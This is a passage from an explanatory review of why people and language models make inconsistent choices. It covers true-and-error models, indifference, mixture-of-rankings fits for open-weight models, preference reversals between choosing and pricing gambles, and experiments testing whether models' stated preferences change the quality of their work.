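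Birnbaum's solution is to look at which answers occur together. In a *true-and-error model*, the respondent has a true preference that stays fixed during a short session but may change between sessions. The experimenter asks each question twice per session and treats any disagreement within the session as an error. If p is the share of sessions in which the respondent truly prefers X to Y, and e is the error rate, then:

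- P(X both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- P(Y both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²
- P(different answers) = 2e(1 − e)

The last line is the swap-error formula applied only within a session, so changes of mind between sessions don't inflate the error rate. Suppose someone prefers X in 60 percent of sessions and has an error rate of 10 percent. If asked twice per session, they choose X both times in 49 percent of sessions, Y both times in 33 percent, and one of each in 18 percent, so their choices within a session agree 82 percent of the time. If their preference in one session is unrelated to their preference in the next, their choices in different sessions agree only about 51 percent of the time. An experimenter who saw only the between-session figure might think the person was guessing.

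With three options, the same method can distinguish real cycles from accidental ones, because accidental cycles seldom repeat. Someone with one ranking and an error rate of 10 percent would give cyclical answers 9 percent of the time, but would give the same cycle twice in a session less than 1 percent of the time. Someone with a cyclical preference and the same error rate would do so 53 percent of the time.

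Birnbaum applied the method to gambles that other researchers had designed to produce cycles. Each gamble had three equally likely prizes, for example:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. A person who always chose the gamble more likely to pay more would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

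Twenty-two people answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's choices were consistent with transitive preferences, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclical preferences at least some of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the experiment. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more often between sessions that were further apart, which independent errors around a fixed ranking wouldn't cause.

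These results show that errors aren't the whole explanation, at least for these gambles and over this many sessions. They may not apply to ordinary choices, since the researchers chose the gambles to provoke cycles. The kidney experiments showed much weaker signs of drift over two weeks. Memory can also distort the results. If a person remembers their first answer and repeats it later in the session, the estimated error rate will be too low, and a cycle that began as an error may look like a real preference.

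Preferences can be unstable without being cyclical. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes people with damage to part of the brain's frontal lobe who chose 15 times between each pair of artworks, brands or gambles. Their answers varied, but each person's choices fit a probabilistic form of transitivity.

### Could people who switch be indifferent?

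A person who values two options equally has no reason to pick the same one every time. In 1959, the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak considered treating every inconsistency as indifference, but warned that this would probably make indifference seem to be everywhere.

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested this idea with 308 people in Britain and Germany. Each participant chose from 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries and saw each menu five times. One of their 75 decisions, picked at random, counted for real money. The researchers merged each person's five answers to a menu. If someone sometimes chose lottery A1 and sometimes A2, the merged answer listed both, as though the person thought them equally good. They then checked whether a single ranking, with ties allowed, could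 explain all of a person's merged answers.

A single preference ranking could fit the merged choices of 80 people, or 26 percent. Thirty-four of them needed no ties in the ranking, while the other 46 needed ties, which represent indifference. Indifference can therefore explain the switching of a substantial minority, but not everyone's, since most people's merged choices contradicted one another even with ties allowed.

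Merging treats a single slip as a tie. Ann, the respondent from an earlier section who makes mistakes on 11 percent of her answers, would give five identical answers on only 55 percent of pairs. The researchers would record her as indifferent on the other 45 percent, although she is indifferent on none. Requiring the ties to fit a ranking offers some protection, because ties caused by random slips often won't fit one. For example, Ann might appear indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but always choose A over C.

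Choices also became more consistent with practice. In the first round of 15 menus, 34 percent of people made choices that fit a ranking without ties. By the last round, 57.5 percent did, although nobody had received feedback or new information. This figure shouldn't have risen if people had been breaking ties at random throughout. They may have made fewer errors, worked out what they wanted, or settled on a habit for breaking ties.

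Dohmen and Gerasimou also tried using response times to distinguish people with fixed rankings and ties from people whose rankings varied. Both explanations fit the choices of 65 of the 80 people. The researchers classified 40 of these 65 as more likely to have a fixed ranking because they answered faster than a cutoff of 10.67 seconds. But the cutoff was the median response time of 15 people whose choices fit only the fixed-ranking explanation. The cutoff would therefore misclassify about half of those 15, so the classification is not very reliable.

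A more direct method is to let people choose both options. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, offered 138 people menus of gift-card pairs, each worth £20, and let them select as many as they liked. Anyone who selected everything on the menu that determined their reward received one of its options at random, which an indifferent person wouldn't mind. People selected both options on 16 percent of two-option menus. Among the 100 people whose choices came reasonably close to a single ranking, 83 percent had at least one tie in that ranking.

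If people were indifferent on 16 percent of pairs and perfectly consistent on the rest, their repeat agreement would be 0.92 when forced to choose. For indifference alone to explain an agreement of 0.8, they would have to be indifferent on 40 percent of pairs. The 16 percent may be too low, because indifferent people lost nothing by selecting just one option, and gift cards may produce fewer ties than gambles. Still, indifference seems to be only part of the reason people switch.

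### When people can't rank the options

A person may also switch because they have no ranking of the two options, so a small bonus may not settle the choice. A missing ranking fits the behaviour of the traveller torn between Rome and Paris better than indifference, which is how Birnbaum describes it. If the two trips were exactly equal in value, adding a dollar to one of them should decide the choice.

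People who have no ranking of the options can look irrational when they are forced to choose. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives." Dohmen and Gerasimou quote them and cite three experiments in which people chose more consistently when they were free not to choose. People probably decline the hardest pairs, so some of that improvement may come from leaving only the easier pairs in the data.

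Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants could answer "I'm not choosing now". If the menu they declined was the one that counted for payment, they had to choose from it at the end and pay a fee of 50 pence or cents. With 75 decisions, the expected cost of declining once was less than a penny. Even so, only about 16 percent of participants declined at least once in the first round, and 15 percent in the last. They declined mostly on menus where no lottery was clearly best.

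People's choices became much more orderly with practice, but they were about as likely to decline to choose at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that practice reduces errors without helping people compare options they find incomparable. However, declining could also be a way to avoid effort. Because the experiment had no group that was forced to choose, it can't show how much inconsistency a forced choice would have added.

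### Do language models have several rankings?

Chawla, Thompson and Young, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a language model's inconsistencies come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. Developers train models on text by millions of people with conflicting values, so a model may answer from one point of view one time and from another the next. The researchers call this a "parliament of thoughts". They claim only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings, not that such rankings exist inside the models.

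They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, using cases from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Each task had 50 items, which makes 1,225 pairs. The models answered every pair repeatedly, with four wordings and both orders of the options.

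The researchers first tested whether one score per item could explain the choices. For every set of three items, they calculated how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then fitted a curve that predicted each choice from the items' average win rates, without assuming a particular shape such as Bradley–Terry's. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve to see how large a shortfall random noise would produce.

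The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every case. Combining answers to different wordings could itself create a mixture, so the researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and order, and the excess remained. Its typical size was between 1 and 9 percentage points in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and task for which the paper gives figures. The exception was Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where the excess was statistically significant but only 0.02 points.

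The test rules out only models that give each item one score and have the same kind of noise on every pair, so it doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that no single ranking could produce these results. As shown above, a respondent with one ranking can violate strong stochastic transitivity if errors are more common on some pairs than on others. Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives each outcome its own variance, can violate it too.

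GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These usual choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits all three.

The labels may also have caused some of the inconsistency. The researchers replaced A and B with random letters so that a model's bias towards a particular letter wouldn't favour any item overall. But as the paper describes the procedure, each pair kept the same two letters for every repeat. If a model tends to choose the letter K, it will favour whichever item has that letter every time the pair comes up. This could produce cycles that persist when the wording and order stay fixed. Drawing new letters for every query would remove the problem.

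### How many rankings?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture model with up to five rankings. In this model, a language model answers each question in three steps:

1. It picks ranking k at random, with probability πₖ.
2. With probability αₖ, it ignores the ranking and flips a coin.
3. Otherwise, it chooses according to the Bradley–Terry scores for that ranking.

If θᵢ and θⱼ are the scores of items i and j in ranking k, the probability of choosing i under that ranking is:

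αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of ranking k. This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. Rankings with little weight add little to it.

| Respondent | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
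| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

The asterisks mark four results where the fitting procedure didn't reliably converge. Figures close to 5 are also doubtful, because the researchers allowed no more than five rankings. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

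The figure of 2.57 for people comes from the combined data of many participants in the Moral Machine experiment. The largest ranking, with 59 percent of the weight, favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26 percent, favors saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. These may well be the views of different people, so the figure doesn't show that any one person has several rankings. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the largest human one, with a correlation of 0.68.

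On factual questions, the extra rankings look more like confusion than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This probably reflects uncertainty about Denver rather than a second set of beliefs about US city populations. The mixture model represents that uncertainty as separate rankings of all 50 cities.

The best evidence for the mixture model is that it often predicts new choices better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking. Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing answers. The mixture matched or beat the single ranking in most cases, with the largest improvements on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The extra structure therefore helps with prediction, but a different model with the same flexibility might do as well. The researchers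 acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they found.

Their own results also suggest that some of the inconsistency has another cause. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture model found only one ranking, yet the earlier test had rejected a single score per item in all eight. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives had one of the largest excess shortfalls, at 7.7 points, and an effective number of rankings of 1.00. Competing rankings can't explain those inconsistencies, but errors that vary from pair to pair could, as could the fixed letters.

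Birnbaum's criticism of choice percentages applies here too. The mixture model uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, not which answers the language model gave together. Each answer came from a separate query, so there were no sessions in which a ranking could have lasted from one question to the next.

### Telling the explanations apart

A respondent with a repeat agreement of 0.8 could be like Ann from the earlier section, who has one ranking but makes errors, or like Ben, who chooses at random on 40 percent of pairs. Ben might do so because he is indifferent between the two options or because he has no ranking of them. A respondent with two rankings that conflict on 40 percent of pairs would also have a repeat agreement of 0.8 if they followed each ranking half the time.

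Asking each question four times, as described earlier, can distinguish the errors from the other explanations. But it can't distinguish between indifference and two rankings, because both make the answers to 40 percent of pairs look like coin flips. The experimenter needs different observations:

| | Errors | Indifference | No ranking | Two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a session | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 if each ranking lasts a session |
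| A small bonus added to one option | Rarely matters | Settles the unstable pairs | Often doesn't settle them | Rarely matters |
| Freedom to answer "equal" or "can't say" | Rarely used | "Equal" on 40% of pairs | "Can't say" on 40% of pairs | Rarely used |
| Changed answers on different pairs | Unrelated | Unrelated | Unrelated | Change together |

The bonus test is most convincing when the experimenter tries it in both directions. If adding a dollar to A makes the respondent choose A nearly every time, and adding it to B instead makes them choose B, the two options must be very close in value. Too large a bonus would determine every choice, so the experimenter should first check that the respondent notices the dollar but doesn't abandon clear favourites for it.

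The last row describes the most direct test for competing rankings. Someone who sometimes puts safety first and sometimes money would be expected to change their answers on many related pairs at once, whereas independent errors would be scattered. A respondent's inconsistent choices may have several of these causes, so an experimenter should expect different patterns in different pairs.

With a language model, the experimenter has to create the sessions by asking about several pairs in one conversation. If the model uses one ranking per conversation, its answers should be consistent within each conversation and change together between conversations. But a model that can see its earlier answers may just give new ones that match them. To test this, the experimenter could begin some conversations with answers that the model didn't choose. If the model's later choices follow the supplied answers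 as closely as they follow its own, the consistency comes from the text of the conversation and isn't evidence that the model had chosen a ranking beforehand.

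## Do consistent choices predict prices and behaviour?

A respondent who has a stable preference for one option should choose it consistently, put a higher price on it and, other things being equal, do more to get it. People often fail the pricing test when the options are gambles. Language models have failed versions of both the pricing and behaviour tests.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

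The casino players in the first section often chose the safer of two bets but asked a higher price for the riskier one, a contradiction called a *preference reversal*. The opposite contradiction, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, is much rarer. Careless mistakes alone would seem likely to produce both.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, asked 184 people at the University of Warwick to choose between two gambles eight times, with other questions in between. The safer gamble offered an 80 percent chance of £12, and the riskier one a 25 percent chance of £50. Participants also valued each gamble four times by moving a slider to the sum they would find just as good as playing it.

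The researchers inferred a second value for each gamble from people's repeated choices between the gamble and sure sums from £4 to £11. Someone who chooses the gamble over £7 but not over £8 values it at about £7.50.

The direct choices were very consistent. Of the 184 people, 144 picked the same gamble all eight times, and repeat agreement averaged about 91 percent. Yet 118 people stated values that contradicted their choices. All but one of them usually chose the safer gamble but valued the riskier one more highly. Eighty-five people chose the safer gamble every time but valued the riskier one at more than £12, the most the safer gamble could pay.

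When the researchers used the values implied by choices instead, they found only 13 contradictions, 12 of them in the usual direction. So people's choices were mostly consistent with each other. Their stated values were also consistent, since people who put a high value on the riskier gamble tended to put a high value on a similar one (rank correlation 0.92). But a person's stated value for the riskier gamble was only weakly related to the value implied by their choices (0.17).

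On average, people stated a value of £18.32 for the riskier gamble, while their choices implied a value of £6.55. The implied value is probably a little low, because the largest sure sum offered was £11. But people chose the gamble over £11 only 15 percent of the time, so offering larger sums would not have closed the gap. For the safer gamble, the two averages were much closer, at £8.87 and £8.18.

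Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that people use different mental processes to price gambles and to choose between them. An old explanation fits their results fairly well, which is that people asked for a price start from the top prize and don't adjust down far enough. This would inflate the price of a gamble with a £50 prize much more than the price of one with a £12 prize.

### How noise can imitate a reversal

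Random variation can produce lopsided contradictions even if nobody's preferences change. Loomes and Pogrebna give an example in which 100 people choose each of two gambles half the time and, on average, think both are worth the same sure sum. They are less certain about the riskier gamble, so their choices about it change more gradually as the sure sum rises. An experimenter then offers a larger sum, with these results:

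- People choose the riskier gamble over the sum 27 percent of the time.
- They choose the safer gamble over the sum 7 percent of the time.
- They choose the safer gamble over the riskier one 50 percent of the time.

In the cycle that corresponds to the usual reversal, a person chooses the riskier gamble over the sum, the sum over the safer gamble, and the safer gamble over the riskier one. The probability of this cycle is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 0.126. The probability of the opposite cycle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 0.026. The experimenter should therefore expect 12 or 13 people to show the usual cycle and only two or three to show the opposite. A standard statistical test would reject chance as the explanation for a 12-to-3 split, even though nobody in the example has a cyclical preference.

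O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, find a related problem in the standard choice–valuation test, which compares the share of people who choose the safer option with the share whose valuations favour it. If the shares differ, researchers usually conclude that preferences aren't stable or that one of the methods is biased. But stable preferences guarantee equal shares only if choices and valuations are equally noisy.

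Suppose everyone in a group values a lottery at exactly $30, but each person acts on that value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. The error has a standard deviation of $10 when people choose and $5 when they state a value.

| Sure amount offered | Choose it over the lottery | State a lower value for the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 31% | 16% |
| $30 | 50% | 50% |
| $35 | 69% | 84% |

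The shares are equal only in the middle row. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove, under assumptions economists often make, that if one method is noisier, the shares match only when the amount offered equals the average person's value for the lottery. Experimenters rarely know that value in advance, so they should expect the shares to differ even if everyone's preferences are stable.

In the top row, people look more cautious when they choose than when they state a value, as they usually do in real experiments. The experimental result may come partly from the amounts that experimenters offer. In one large dataset that O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed, the amount offered was below the average valuation in about 70 percent of observations, and choices appeared to be noisier than valuations.

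### A better test of choices against valuations

Noise can move a share towards 50 percent, but if errors are equally likely in either direction, it shouldn't move one person's chance of picking an option past 50 percent. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the same is true of a group if people's preferences are spread evenly around the average and unrelated to how noisy their answers are. The two shares should then be on the same side of 50 percent.

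They applied this test to 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent papers. The standard test rejected equal shares in 67 percent of the earlier experiments and 55 percent of the recent ones. The new test rejected stable preferences in only 20 percent and 12 percent, respectively.

However, the new test can miss real differences between choices and valuations. The recent experiments recorded both for each person, which allowed a more sensitive analysis. The researchers assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves, and estimated the average preference separately from choices and from valuations. The two averages differed significantly in about 80 percent of 84 groups of experiments, but choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half the groups. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure amount with a lottery with two possible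 outcomes, and less cautious when the lottery had three.

These results count against stable preferences only if the bell-curve assumptions are right, and the valuations in these data were noticeably skewed.

Noise of the kind O'Donoghue and colleagues consider can't explain the Warwick results. People picked the safer gamble in 80 percent of direct choices, but only 14 percent of people stated a higher value for it. These shares fall on opposite sides of 50 percent and differ by 66 percentage points. Even under O'Donoghue and colleagues' weakest assumptions, which require only that errors are equally likely in either direction, noise could produce a difference of at most 50 points.

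Errors in pricing may be lopsided, though. A person unsure what the riskier gamble is worth can name any price between zero and £50 without being obviously wrong, which leaves more room to overstate its value than to understate it.

### Do models price the gambles they choose?

Language models also show the classic preference reversal. In a preregistered experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 chose between the gambles in 28 pairs and, in separate queries, named a selling price for each gamble. Each model answered every question ten times.

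Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price. The probability that a randomly selected choice contradicts a randomly selected price comparison is:

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

For example, if a model chooses the safer gamble 80 percent of the time but gives it the higher price only 35 percent of the time, the inconsistency is (0.80 × 0.65) + (0.20 × 0.35) = 0.59.

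At the lowest reasoning settings, the average inconsistency was 48.4 percent, close to the 50 percent that random answers would give. The models don't appear to have been guessing, though, because guessing would produce both kinds of contradiction equally often. They chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher 38.9 percent of the time, and did the opposite only 9.5 percent of the time. They were also rarely inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better than the other.

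At the highest reasoning settings, inconsistency fell to 30.7 percent. Reasoning may help because a model that works out each gamble's average payoff can base both answers on those averages.

The smallest inconsistency that the two shares allow is the difference between c and v. In the experiment, this difference averaged 34.2 percentage points at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1 at the highest. These averages are evidence, though not conclusive, that noise can't explain the contradictions. With only ten answers to each question, a model that guessed would show an average difference of about 16 points. A model with stable preferences could also show a difference if its choices were noisier than its prices, as in the table above. Counting the pairs in which c and v are clearly on opposite sides of 50 percent would be more informative.

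The cause of the models' reversals is unknown. Choosing and pricing may draw attention to different features of a gamble, as Slovic suggested for people. The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about preference reversals and may have learned the pattern from published examples.

### Do a model's prices fit together?

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether each model's prices for more ordinary goods agree with one another. Six models read a description of what a customer wanted and answered questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. Others showed two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

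If each item has a single dollar value to the customer, the answers to the first kind of question determine the answer to the second:

price change = (value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A)

Suppose a model estimates that flight A is worth $400 to the customer and flight B is worth $450. If A costs $300 and B costs $320, the customer gains $100 from A and $130 from B, so B's price could rise by $30 before the customer became indifferent between the flights. If the model instead estimates that B's price could rise by $80, its answers disagree by $50.

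Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and compared the average answers, which reduces the effect of random variation between single answers. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 20 to 42 of the 48 comparisons, but the answers clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six. The models were therefore much more consistent about which offer was better than about how much better it was. There may have been more reversals, since the researchers counted one only when both results were statistically clear.

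The researchers also looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 percent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotel rooms. All six models failed the overall test of whether one set of values could explain their average answers.

The number of failed tests is a poor guide to which model is most consistent. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant disagreements but the largest error for hotel rooms. This is probably because its answers varied more, which made its averages less precise and real disagreements harder to detect.

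The test assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to the customer at any price, which may be wrong for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also didn't ask people the same questions, and people might be no more consistent. Still, a shopping assistant that relied on these models could recommend a different hotel depending on how its developer worded the question.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

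Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences models express in pairwise choices affect the quality of their work. They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, choose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. For each model and domain, they fitted a version of Thurstone's model to most of the choices and used it to predict the rest.

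The predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 percent of the time for every model and domain. Accuracy was high partly because many of the choices were easy. In the three domains about saving lives, the options also differed in how many people or animals would be saved, and the models almost always valued saving more members of the same group above saving fewer.

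The researchers then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. They compared each pair in both orders and could call it a tie.

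The judges compared 8,400 pairs of entries and called more than half of them ties. Among the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement.

This result would mean little if nothing in the prompt could change the quality of the writing, or if the judges couldn't detect a change. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tried other changes to the prompt. Each win rate in the table is for the version named first.

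| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More preferred outcome vs less preferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| More preferred outcome vs care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Strong appeal for effort vs no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Model called "world-class" vs "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

An appeal for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, which shows that the models could write better than they did without one. The appeal made reports on technical failures about 66 words longer on average, while offering a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

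The less preferred outcomes were often good too. For example, saving one person ranks below saving 1,000, but it is still worth writing a good essay for. A model that tried equally hard for both would produce the same null result as one that cared about neither. The researchers partly answer this objection by comparing prompts that offered outcomes of different value with prompts that offered nothing. The models wrote no better for more valuable outcomes, even for saving 1,000 human lives.

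Across all the pairs, a larger gap between the two outcomes in the model's ranking also didn't significantly raise the preferred side's win rate. The 10 percent of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57 percent, so very strong preferences may have a small effect. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays didn't raise the preferred side's win rate either, and preferred outcomes didn't reliably improve their answers to coding or mathematics problems.

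### Principles, games and choices in context

An earlier comparison, with models from 2025 and before, found that choices often depart from stated principles. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) put 23 general questions about risk, fairness, morality and other subjects to models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They worded each question ten ways to measure how often a model endorsed a principle, then measured how often its choices in specific situations followed that principle. The two rates differed on average by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

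Some of these differences aren't contradictions. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing partners. In the matching choice, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and picks which of two women he likes. A model could answer that most people care more about looks, then choose as if Peter doesn't, without contradicting itself.

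The model is also asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then has to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, with no neutral option. Choosing "she" for every nurse and "he" for every engineer would follow a stereotype, but choosing "she" once isn't evidence of stereotyping.

In a third example, a model answers whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then chooses whether a car should hit two people to save five. Someone could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

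Strategic games provide a cleaner comparison because researchers can estimate the same preferences from games and from standard tests made up of one-off decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did this and found that the models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the tests than in the games. Someone who used the tests to predict how the models would play would therefore overestimate their generosity.

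### Could the preferences still be real?

A model that doesn't work harder for an outcome may still prefer it, because a preference could affect how the model ranks outcomes without affecting how much effort it puts into a task. A translator, for example, may much prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both.

There is some evidence that models' preferences affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Giving advice resembles choosing between outcomes much more than writing a better essay does.

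A bias in favour of one nationality could do harm when a model chooses between outcomes, such as when it allocates medical supplies or decides whose request to handle first, even if the bias never affected the quality of the model's writing. Zhou and Ackerman argue that models' seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, because they don't motivate behaviour as desires do in people, but a preference could affect these choices without motivating behaviour in that way.

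The models may also not have treated the offer as real. Sponsors rarely save 1,000 lives in return for the best essay, and nothing in the prompt showed that this one would. Zhou and Ackerman's harmful outcomes did make the writing worse, so the models didn't ignore what the sponsor promised. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the mention of harm alone might have made the writing worse, whether or not the models treated the offer as real.

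If disbelief explains the result, the original choices are also in doubt, because the models' answers didn't actually save anyone. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants knew that their answers could affect how much money they received. Researchers could give models a similar reason to take the questions seriously by promising small donations, making them, and including the receipts in later prompts.

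The models may also have been playing different roles, choosing between outcomes as a moral adviser would and writing essays as a contestant would. Ford and colleagues' models were estimating what a customer would pay, so their contradictory prices may reflect poor estimates of someone else's values. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites several studies in which giving a model a persona substantially changed the preferences it expressed.

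Researchers could test this explanation by assigning the model the same role for the choices, the prices and the work. If the contradictions largely disappeared, differences between roles would be the likely cause. But a developer would then have to measure the model's preferences in the role it will have when people use it.
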